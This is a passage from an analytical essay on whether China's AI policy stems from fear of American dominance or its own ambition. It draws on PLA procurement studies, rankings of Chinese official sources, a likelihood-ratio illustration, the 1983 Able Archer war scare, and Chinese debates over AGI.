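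The projects look mostly civilian. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work on subjects including fusion, enzymes, geothermal energy and particle physics. A project to extract rare earths from American sources would reduce dependence on China, which is consistent with prudent competitiveness. Another, on chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, could have military uses.

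China's actions cast some doubt on Li's claim that building a central national platform reflects a misunderstanding of how AI develops. On 23 December 2025, two weeks after Li's article appeared, China launched an AI system that uses the national supercomputing network to do scientific research autonomously, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). China could hardly have built it in the month after Trump's order, so its planners had probably reached a similar idea independently.

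The Genesis Mission is a poor test of whether the United States could dominate. Its $5 billion is about a hundredth of the $500 billion that Xiao cites for Stargate. A decisive American lead would more likely come from a private project, and Genesis could fail completely without making that less likely.

So far, the evidence from 2026 at the frontier supports Li's claim that no country can monopolise AI. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, although Chinese developers still had to work around a shortage of computing power, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) observed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The United States kept a small lead, which would matter much more if AI took over AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a country six months ahead could make five years' worth of progress at today's pace before its rival reached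 the point where the leader had started.

Di forecast a financial crash between 2026 and 2030, so it is too early to judge that prediction. A crash would not necessarily end American leadership. American companies went on to lead the internet industry after the internet bubble burst, which is Di's own comparison, even though the NASDAQ share index fell by more than 70 per cent. His suggestion that AI might approach superhuman ability without ever reaching it now looks less plausible, because progress in 2026, including Claude Mythos's skill at hacking, showed no sign of levelling off.

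Li does not appear to have revised the forecast in English, but may have published a later view in Chinese. The 2026 *Qiushi* article on hegemonic conduct is also credited to a Li Yan. If this is the same person, Li has moved from asking whether America can dominate to asking how it treats the countries that catch up. Xiao made no testable forecast. Sun revisited his reading of the security strategy after the United States went to war with Iran. He said the war confirmed that Trump's written strategies are only a loose guide to what he does, and that crises elsewhere still distract Washington from China. But he did not think Chinese analysts would conclude that Washington had abandoned its broader shift.

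## The view that fear of America does not explain China's AI policy

Some American analysts think the security dilemma is the wrong explanation for China's AI policy. In their view, China's leaders have their own ambitions and would build military AI and seek technological self-reliance whatever Washington did. To these analysts, Chinese complaints about hegemony look like excuses for a policy Beijing had already chosen. This is the deterrence model applied to China, and it implies that American restraint would only give China time to catch up.

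Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of several chip companies. They argue that the United States and China have incompatible goals for the world order, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape it. They attribute "revisionist intentions" to China and say it is planning an invasion of Taiwan. They think Beijing supports international limits on AI because China is behind in leading models and hardware and would gain if everyone slowed down. They also expect China to cheat on any treaty, while American law would force American companies to comply. They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud computing and expertise, and developing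 AI as quickly as possible.

They fault Trump's AI Action Plan for lacking "geopolitical perspective" because it mentions China only twice. Cai Cuihong sees the same plan as part of a contest for dominance over the world's AI ecosystem.

They argue that nobody could verify an AI treaty, because AI weapons rely on the same technology that businesses use. If so, China's spending on AI cannot reveal a plan to overturn the world order either, and their case has to rest on other conduct. They cite Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets in 2025, the year Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation. (By their own account, Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) The episode is a good reason to distrust Chinese promises, but frightened states spy too. The article explains China's support for AI agreements as a trick, and would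 presumably explain a refusal as ambition, so nothing China does in diplomacy could count against its view.

### Self-reliance before the chip controls

The history of China's self-reliance policy supports this view more firmly. China began a 15-year science plan based on "indigenous innovation" in 2006, announced the industrial programme Made in China 2025 in 2015, and published a national AI plan in 2017. All three came before the chip controls of October 2022. According to Kot's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, the AI plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to achieve "leapfrog developments" in military capability. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes American controls since 2018 as a response to such policies, whereas in most Chinese accounts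 the controls came first.

Chinese industry leaders also say that access to American chips would not change their plans. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering" even if China brought in Nvidia's chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, published the testimony to Congress that quotes him.

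But the early plans were less inward-looking than their slogans, and their ambition was commercial, of a kind most governments share. According to East Asia Forum's *Embattled China seeks greater technological self-reliance* (2021), links with the world economy remained a core part of policy under both Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Naughton and colleagues (2023) found that planners first chose industries for their economic promise, and that the balance later shifted dramatically towards security.

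The early dates also do not rule out fear. An article on China-US Focus describes the plans of 2015 and 2017 as ways to counter American dominance and avoid "strangulation". The China Leadership Monitor, an American journal on Chinese politics, reports that Xi worried about dependence on foreigners before Washington exploited it. The dates show that the 2022 controls did not start the drive for self-reliance, but not what China would have done without any fear of the United States.

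### Qi Haotian's objection

Qi Haotian, who teaches international studies at Peking University, also thinks fear is an incomplete explanation, but for both countries' policies. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) begins with what sounds like an ordinary spiral, in which each side fears falling behind, sees the other's new deployments as pressure, and spends as much or more to catch up. Qi writes that the two could "win the race but lose security".

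Qi then writes that this is "not simply a 'security dilemma'" and could be worse, because each country hopes to use the new technology to change the status quo in its own favour. In Glaser's terms, both would be greedy and insecure. Reassuring such a state removes only some of its reasons to arm, and threatening it gives it more.

The Chinese government says it does not seek an AI arms race. Qi repeats this but adds that in reality neither side is willing to appear weak. A scholar in Beijing has little to gain from telling foreign readers that China wants more than safety, so the admission deserves more weight than a denial would. It is also diplomatic, because it blames both powers equally. The essay reappeared in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which draws on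 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution. The collection came out a month after Trump and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI.

Qi does not say which changes China wants. If Qi means control of Taiwan, American hawks would agree. But a better military balance would also be a change in China's favour, and China might want that only to be safe. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which might tempt the weaker side to use them first. China has the smaller arsenal, so it could want to change that balance out of fear alone.

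Qi expects neither side to give up a military advantage voluntarily, so recommends modest steps. One is an emergency channel for checking whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, faked or spreading, without assigning blame. It would be useful even if each government rightly suspected the other of ambition.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

Procurement records are better evidence than speeches of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown's CSET, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications,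 cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies.

Many of the requests were for ways to overcome American strengths, especially at sea and in space. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on targets, track satellites and interfere with their signals. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, which Probasco and colleagues link to its doubts about its own officers.

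Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems, and could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything it asked for. They did not count requests by purpose, so the emphasis on American strengths is their judgement. The original documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so its findings are hard for outsiders to check.

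The requests are poor evidence of motive. China would want to find American submarines whether it feared the American navy or planned to seize Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would call either motive defensive, whereas Washington would call seizing Taiwan aggression. The records do confirm that the PLA is preparing to fight American forces, but it would do so with either motive.

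The PLA asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and for tools to search phones for signs of gambling. American policy does not explain these requests, so at least part of China's military AI has other causes. In these cases, the cause seems to be the Party's wish for control at home rather than an ambition to dominate abroad.

The study also cannot show whether the PLA sped up AI procurement in response to the October 2022 chip controls, because every request in it came after them. The PLA was buying military AI well before the controls, however. Kot cites an earlier CSET study of 343 AI contracts from 2020, which covered autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and target recognition. The two studies used different kinds of document, so comparing their totals would not show whether the pace changed.

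Probasco and colleagues also found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips and concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA. An official in Washington could reasonably agree without knowing whether the PLA was acting from fear or ambition.

### The same problem seen from Washington

Kot's thesis is mainly about why American export controls became so broad. Kot argues that Washington feels more threatened when it finds China's civilian and military uses of technology harder to tell apart. This is Jervis's second variable applied to trade. How hard the uses are to tell apart depends partly on the technology, since a general-purpose AI model can serve almost anyone. But Kot thinks it also depends on the country, especially on how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian industry works with the armed forces.

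Kot tests the idea against the history of American controls. The United States embargoed trade with China from the Korean War until 1971, assuming that any gain to China's economy would help its army. In the 1980s it treated China as a partner against the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes and artillery radar, so it had little reason to separate civilian from military buyers. It stopped arms sales after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 but kept selling technology to civilians, a separation that China's market reforms made seem realistic. Under rules set in 1996, for example, civilian buyers in China could import, without a licence, computers more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could.

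Under Xi, China's civilian and military buyers became much harder to tell apart. His policy of "military-civil fusion" encouraged private companies to supply the armed forces, and the Party tightened its hold on business. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the American Entity List for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the Commerce Department largely gave up trying to separate the two kinds of buyer and restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

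If Kot is right, Americans infer some of the ambition they see in China's AI industry from how China organises its economy, and they may infer too much. Kot cites an official Chinese figure that fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Kot also cites the scholar Tai Ming Cheung's finding that public and private institutions mix even more deeply in American defence innovation than in China's. A Chinese official who applied Kot's test to the Pentagon's contracts with American AI companies would also have reason to worry.

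Kot admits that the thesis covers only one case and leaves out how China sees the United States. Kot also raises the more serious objection that hostility could cause both the controls and the belief that every Chinese company serves the army. The history gives this objection some support, because the turning points of 1971 and 1989 followed changes in political relations rather than any sudden change in how easy China's economy was to understand. Kot's explanation works better for the period since 2019, when American officials named military-civil fusion as a reason for listing 175 Chinese companies.

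### Telling ambition from fear

China's government is probably both ambitious and afraid. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a "long-standing" drive for self-reliance. It is harder to tell how much each motive contributes, but the pace of China's programmes offers one test. They should accelerate after each American shock if fear matters, and continue at much the same speed if China's leaders are simply following their own plan.

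*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this question. It uses software to trace how two groups of phrases, one about information security and the other about chokepoints and self-reliance, spread through Chinese government documents from 2005 to 2022. As Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology* explains, official attention rose at two moments when Beijing discovered what the United States could do and was doing. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) dates Chinese alarm about chips to the 2018 export controls on the telecoms company ZTE, and says the controls of 2022 and 2023 intensified the push for self-reliance. Ambition alone would not explain these jumps. But the phrases only measure what worried officials, and a ministry can write about self-reliance without spending more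 on it.

Chinese companies' choices suggest the same. An article in American Affairs disputes the common claim that China has always pursued self-reliance aggressively, at least in semiconductors. Chinese chip factories were reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools because they had to compete with the best factories in the world. The article argues that they would have stayed reluctant without American controls. If so, the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

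However, China can change pace after an American event without responding to American policy. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing the technological competition and about ideological control at home. An American company caused this alarm by releasing a popular product, and the Chinese government responded in part by regulating its own AI industry.

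The test is weaker when the controls are eased. Washington reopened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, and a few weeks later Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) predicted that China would not slow its efforts to make its own chips. A buyer who has been cut off once will want another supplier even after sales resume, especially when the seller reviews each case and can stop again, so this is weak support for the deterrence model's claim that fear was never the reason. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China is now so committed to making its own chips that strict controls would hardly add to the effort. If that is correct, neither pressure nor relief will change the pace much any more, and evidence from before 2023 is more useful than anything China does now. PLA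 requests from 2020 to 2022, collected in the same way as CSET's later set, would be especially helpful. A sharp rise just after October 2022 would suggest that the controls had frightened the PLA into buying more, while a steady climb through those years would favour the view that it was carrying out existing plans.

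## What Chinese public sources can show about what leaders believe

Procurement records show what Chinese officers wanted to buy, but to learn what leaders believe, outsiders depend mostly on what people in China say and write in public. In the RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Howard Wang (2025) explains that Party members argue over policy in *neibu* (internal) channels, which are restricted to their own organisations. Officials publish the result in *gongkai* (open) channels once the leaders have agreed on it. A speech by Xi Jinping about AI therefore shows what the leadership decided to say. Scholars write more freely, but many have no way of knowing what Xi thinks.

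### Ranking the sources

The best-known ranking of Chinese sources is in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study of how Beijing has warned its adversaries before using or threatening force. It describes three parallel hierarchies. In the first, the Party's general secretary and the premier rank above Politburo members, who rank above ordinary ministers. In the second, a statement by the whole government outranks one by the Foreign Ministry, which outranks anything its spokesperson says. The third covers commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Their ranking can be extended to the sources that matter for AI roughly as follows, from highest authority to lowest:

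| Source | Speaks for | Main weakness as evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and Party documents | The leadership as a whole | Often vague |
| Ministry statements | The government | Officials choose the words to influence foreigners |
| *People's Daily* editorials and commentator articles | The Party's Central Committee | They give the agreed line and leave out the debate |
| *People's Daily* articles under pen names | A department or its writing team | Specialists disagree about their rank |
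| *PLA Daily* | The newspaper | The armed services compete for money |
| State-affiliated institutes | The institute | Outsiders can't tell which papers leaders use |
| University scholars | Themselves | Some are well informed and others only prolific |
| English-language outlets | Their editors, unless they carry an official text | They write for foreigners |

On this ranking, Xi's July 2026 complaint in Shanghai about stretching the idea of national security counts for more than anything Chinese officials have said about "AI hegemony". Wang's study is about *tifa*, set phrases that leaders use to announce a policy and officials then repeat word for word. A phrase counts as a *tifa* only if it clearly comes from the leaders or a central institution. The Commerce Ministry and an author in *Qiushi* have used "AI hegemony", but that may not be enough to make it a *tifa*.

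Even phrases from Xi himself can be unclear. Brookings found three possible meanings for a line of his about strategic deterrence, which neither he nor other officials ever explained. Xi has also told the armed forces to become "world-class". The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* points out that this could mean having the best weapons, being able to beat the United States in a regional war, or operating all over the world. Party leaders may not have decided which they want.

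Wang Yi's remark at the United Nations about AI and hegemony carries more weight than similar remarks by Foreign Ministry spokespeople, because he sits on the Politburo. Godwin and Miller do not rank the Commerce Ministry's spokespeople, who presumably carry about as much weight as the Foreign Ministry's. The two writers also advise caution with leaders' words that appear only in foreign media, since no Chinese official has checked the translation.

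*People's Daily* is the only newspaper that speaks for the Central Committee, and it does so only in its editorials and commentator articles. Much of its foreign-policy commentary appears under pen names, which the China Media Project says let powerful departments voice official positions and show their authority to Party insiders. The most familiar is Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), the American scholar Michael Swaine first called such articles "quasi-authoritative" but later described them as, "at best", a prominent group of non-authoritative ones. Wang still treats them as authoritative, though often alarmist. If Wang is right, a Zhong Sheng attack on American chip policy signals official alarm, but on Swaine's later view it is weak evidence of what leaders believe.

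Godwin and Miller rank even *PLA Daily* editorials a step or more below those in *People's Daily*. An article by a single officer carries even less authority. A RAND analysis of Chinese military writings (2026) found that some PLA researchers favour mission command, which gives junior commanders more freedom to decide, although Beijing prefers central political control. So an officer who writes about American military AI may be arguing against his superiors' views.

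State institutes and scholars have little formal authority but may have influence. Air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" before Xi asked the whole PLA to become world-class, and Wang thinks Xi very probably took the phrase from them. Outsiders could not have known at the time that these theorists were the ones to follow. The Asan Forum article suggests that experts are most useful on questions the Party has not settled or is reconsidering. Whether a lead in AI could be decisive may be one of those questions. If so, outsiders can learn something about the choices the leadership faces from the disagreement between Cai Cuihong and Li Yan.

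### Sources of error

Some statements are made only to influence foreigners. In May 2021 Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote on Twitter that Chinese missiles would very probably hit Australian bases if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) judged the threat by its context, content, audience, authority and spread. Hu had written in English, Chinese-language state media hardly repeated him, and the Defence Ministry had criticised Australia without threatening it. RAND concluded that Beijing was almost certainly not sending a serious warning. Comparing what foreign and domestic audiences are told is also useful for AI. The Lowy Institute reads Zhong Sheng's attacks on American trade policy partly as an appeal to developing countries and an attempt to isolate Washington. A diplomat with that aim would call American AI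 policy hegemonic whether or not anyone in Beijing feared it.

Officials also repeat their leaders' phrases to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. A hundred articles with the same phrase may therefore reflect one decision. Wang warns against counting words within a single document, as many analysts did when "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. A Party newspaper had already criticised this way of reading in 2012. Wang's objection does not apply to Tan and colleagues' study of self-reliance, because Wang thinks the spread of a phrase across documents does show how far officials have accepted a policy. An official's conspicuous failure to repeat a phrase can be a sign of dispute.

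Money is another reason to exaggerate a threat. According to the Asan Forum article, China's navy has arguably stressed distant missions because they require expensive ships, while the army stresses its part in a Taiwan campaign. Wang notes that the government often pays scholars to develop new concepts. Officers and professors who warn of American military AI may be sincere, but they may also be seeking funding.

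Translations can leave out what matters most in the Chinese text. On 13 May 2026, the morning Trump arrived in Beijing, the state institute CICIR published a report on relations with the United States in Chinese and English. Garcia (2026) compared the two versions in *Lost in Translation*. The English text describes struggle "as a tool for cooperation and stability". A literal translation of the Chinese is "seeking cooperation through struggle, seeking stability through struggle". This formula comes from the Maoist tradition, in which struggle continues during cooperation and secures better terms. The report also says China has reached a "comprehensive stalemate" with America. Stalemate was Mao's name for the middle phase of a protracted war, after which the weaker side goes on the offensive.

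Garcia sees the report as close to an official assessment, because CICIR belongs to the Ministry of State Security and writes mainly for the Party's top foreign-policy commission. That is plausible, but Godwin and Miller's ranking does not give an institute's paper that much authority. The versions also differ less than Garcia suggests. The English text kept the reference to a stalemate, and CICIR's Li Yan had already written of a "protracted war" in English. As evidence about beliefs, the report indicates more confidence than fear. It assumes that America wants to contain China and argues that America is failing.

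Silence is harder to interpret. The Foreign Ministry and Xi did not repeat the word "stalemate" in the weeks after the summit. Garcia takes this as a sign that the idea belongs to the security services and is not just a phrase for outsiders. But officials would also have avoided the word if they disagreed with the idea or did not want to annoy Trump. Treating both repetition and silence as evidence that a phrase is important would make the claim impossible to disprove.

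Not everyone thinks these problems are getting worse. Alice Miller argued in 2018 that the old methods still work despite the sweeping changes in Chinese media. Wang adds that Xi's tighter control has made the official line more consistent. But it has also closed archives to foreigners and restricted the data that can leave China, so researchers have less to check the official line against.

### Comparing words with actions

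Xi said in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite pictures soon showed that it was militarising them. The Asan Forum article uses this case to recommend comparing what China's leaders say with what they build and do.

China's actions matched its words in its quarrel with Vietnam. On 7 November 1978 the Foreign Ministry wrote that China had shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance" over border clashes. Three days later a *People's Daily* editorial told Hanoi "not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings", and on 25 December another said that China had now given clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979. Minor commentators use much of the same language, so Godwin and Miller advise readers to pay more attention to who issues a warning than to how harsh it sounds.

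But high-level warnings do not always end in war. In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called the island's relations with the mainland "special state-to-state" relations. *People's Daily* revived a byline, "Observer", unused since the 1960s, and ran six commentator articles in ten days in September. According to Godwin and Miller, these warnings were the sharpest since the Cold War. The warnings subsided after 16 September. President Clinton had assured Jiang Zemin on 11 September that American policy on Taiwan was unchanged, and Taiwan's bid for a United Nations seat had just failed.

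Comparing statements before and after an event can suggest that reassurance works, as the spiral model predicts. In this case, two welcome events came within days of each other, so nobody can say which one calmed Beijing. Godwin and Miller were also studying threats, which governments make to change others' behaviour. A threat is better evidence of how much Beijing cares about something than of whether it is afraid.

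### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The calculation is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese leaders strongly fear American dominance through AI. A ministry then issues a harsh statement, which the analyst thinks was 95 per cent likely if the leaders have this fear and 85 per cent likely if they do not. The statement is only about 1.12 times as likely if they have it, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.12 to 1, a probability of about 53 per cent.

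All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if leaders are afraid | Chance if they are not | Ratio | Estimate moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh statement | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| No harsh statement | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Costly countermeasure | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| The same countermeasure, if China had other reasons for it | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |

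The 85 per cent figure is high because Chinese officials denounce American policy so often. A Hudson Institute commentary called their language before Trump's visit "almost ritualistic". Officials may also fear something other than American AI. Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing acts from an instinctive fear that Washington wants to break up China and end Party rule. A leader with that fear would approve a harsh statement about chips even if he thought an American lead in AI was harmless.

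Ten harsh statements would raise the estimate to about 75 per cent if they were independent, but they rarely are. When nine officials repeat what the first one said, the estimate should stay close to 53 per cent.

In this example, silence is more informative than a harsh statement, because officials would almost certainly make one whether or not leaders were afraid. Silence is less informative before a summit if officials avoid harsh statements regardless of what they believe. The chance of a statement might then be 40 per cent if leaders are afraid and 35 per cent if they are not, so silence would lower the estimated probability of fear only from 50 to 48 per cent.

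An expensive countermeasure can be much better evidence of what leaders believe than a statement, since a government that is not afraid has less reason to take it. But it is hard to estimate how likely China was to take the step anyway. Spending on domestic chips fits the last row of the table better than the third, because planners wanted a Chinese chip industry long before the American controls. China's other responses to the controls may also be steps it would have taken anyway.

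### Soviet fears in 1983

American officials faced a similar problem in the last decade of the Cold War. Soviet leaders said publicly that they feared war, and American analysts disagreed about whether they meant it or were "just huffing and puffing". In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021) recounts the exercise's script, in which a proxy war in Yemen spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

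Documents that became public later showed that the Soviet alarm was more than public rhetoric. The KGB had a secret programme, known as RYaN, whose agents' "main objective" was to report on Western plans for a first strike. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that obtains secret records, found that features of the exercise matched the signs RYaN agents in Britain were looking for. A secret programme is much better evidence of Soviet fears than a speech, because the KGB could not use it to impress foreigners. President Reagan came to suspect that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", although his intelligence agencies remained divided.

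Historians still disagree about how dangerous the Able Archer exercise was. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) published a top-secret report in which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, calls the war scare a myth of the period and disputes that the exercise led Soviet leaders to consider striking first. The National Security Archive rejects that description, citing Soviet statements, military reactions to NATO exercises and the KGB programme.

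Both sides could be partly right, because a government can fear an American attack without believing that a particular exercise is the start of one. RYaN is good evidence of that general fear, at least within the KGB, but much weaker evidence of what the Politburo thought that November. The Advisory Board's report is an American judgement of what the Soviets believed, and the Russian archives that might settle the matter are now closed.

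In October 2020, Chinese officials worried that the American military might provoke a war to influence the presidential election. *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fear was baseless but strong enough that senior American officials sent reassurances. Americans who knew that no attack was coming could easily have dismissed the alarm as propaganda, as some had dismissed Soviet alarm in 1983.

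## Whether Beijing believes a decisive AI lead is possible

Chinese leaders can fear that the United States will use superintelligence to dominate China only if they think it could succeed. They would have to believe that AI will become far more capable than it is today, and that whoever builds it will be able to control it and stay ahead long enough to use it. A government that saw AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, could still resent American chip controls, which make China poorer and its army weaker. But it would have no reason to think that being a year behind might leave it unable to resist Washington. At worst, it might worry that Americans believed a decisive lead was possible and would take reckless risks to get one.

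### Policies for spreading AI

Much of China's AI policy aims to put the technology to use. The government's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying contrasts this approach with American policy in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In Lu's account, the United States follows a "model-centric" path, treating AGI as the goal, concentrating computing power on better models and relying on a few large companies. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up places to try AI out and spreads it through the economy.

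Lu thinks both paths are rational. The American path brings faster breakthroughs but may lock the country into one technical approach. China's is more stable, but it is hard to coordinate and nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the rest would be unlikely to choose a path with such unpredictable timing if it could avoid it.

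In March 2026, China's 15th Five-Year Plan called for efforts to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Lu's article, published three months later, also says that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", which is too strong. Lu may be reading the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, as "general-purpose AI", which it can also mean. Qian thinks that reading no longer works, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI will probably arrive within years and change almost everything.

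In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), Kyle Chan reaches a similar view by looking at companies. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching human-level AI. Chan finds that Chinese developers are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and use in the physical world. They store the numbers in their models less precisely to save memory, give models away so that others build on them, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. With a few exceptions, they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history.

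Chan attributes this partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. A company that can't buy enough chips has to build efficient models whatever it believes about superintelligence, so their efficiency is weak evidence of its beliefs. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That would have been enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered across small data centres, many of them partly idle. A government convinced that AGI was near would probably have tried to bring them together.

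### A slower road to AGI

Many Chinese scientists who do expect AGI think it will come by a different route. According to Qian, the leading American labs are betting that AI will write the code for its own successors, the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Chinese scientists more often think AI will need a body, so that it can learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, act through a robot and improve by learning from the result. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring such approaches. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who similarly defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

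If these scientists are right, one country is much less likely to gain a decisive lead. Robots can learn only as fast as events happen in the physical world, and China can make robots cheaply and in large numbers. The theory also suits a country with many factories and too few chips, and Qian suspects the chip shortage helped make the theory popular.

Qian also warns that Chinese labs may be automating AI research without using the American terms for it. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searches Chinese documents only for "AGI" could miss much of the relevant work.

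### Company founders and the 2025 debate

Some Chinese founders are as ambitious as any in California. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Johnson (2025) reported that in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Such statements may be partly meant to impress investors, and not all founders agree with them. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI of the time was "far from AGI". Founders can also want superintelligence without expecting a decisive lead. A founder who starts behind OpenAI and still hopes to reach superintelligence presumably thinks that followers can catch up.

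In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the argument as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat America to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer pointed out that the Politburo had called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Believer also cited the Bank of China's promise in January 2025 to give AI companies 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, and noted that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, had called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

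The Skeptic replied that an article in *People's Daily* had explained the Politburo's phrase as AI that can do many tasks, and had described it as at an early stage. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. The bank's money was also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case on government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China that year, also found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

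Both assessments are more than a year old. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their public tone.

### Rong and Hu on war with AGI

The Chinese text that comes closest to describing a decisive lead is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which the military newspaper *PLA Daily* published on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both work at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

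Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it to speed up science itself, and to make autonomous weapons so fast and numerous that attack becomes easier than defence or, in Jervis's terms, offence has the advantage. The best defence would then be to strike first, which would trigger "new security dilemmas". They write that when the two sides are unequal, the weaker "may have no opportunity to act at all", and they tell readers to prepare for an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

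But they do not predict a lasting monopoly. They expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear weapons, a point Li Yan also makes in arguing that no country can monopolise AI. They also doubt that AGI would be the ultimate deterrent, because it would deter much less if commanders refused to let it fire weapons on its own. The editor was more cautious, warning in a note beside the article that people who think they have come 90 per cent of the way to general AI often find they have barely passed 10 per cent.

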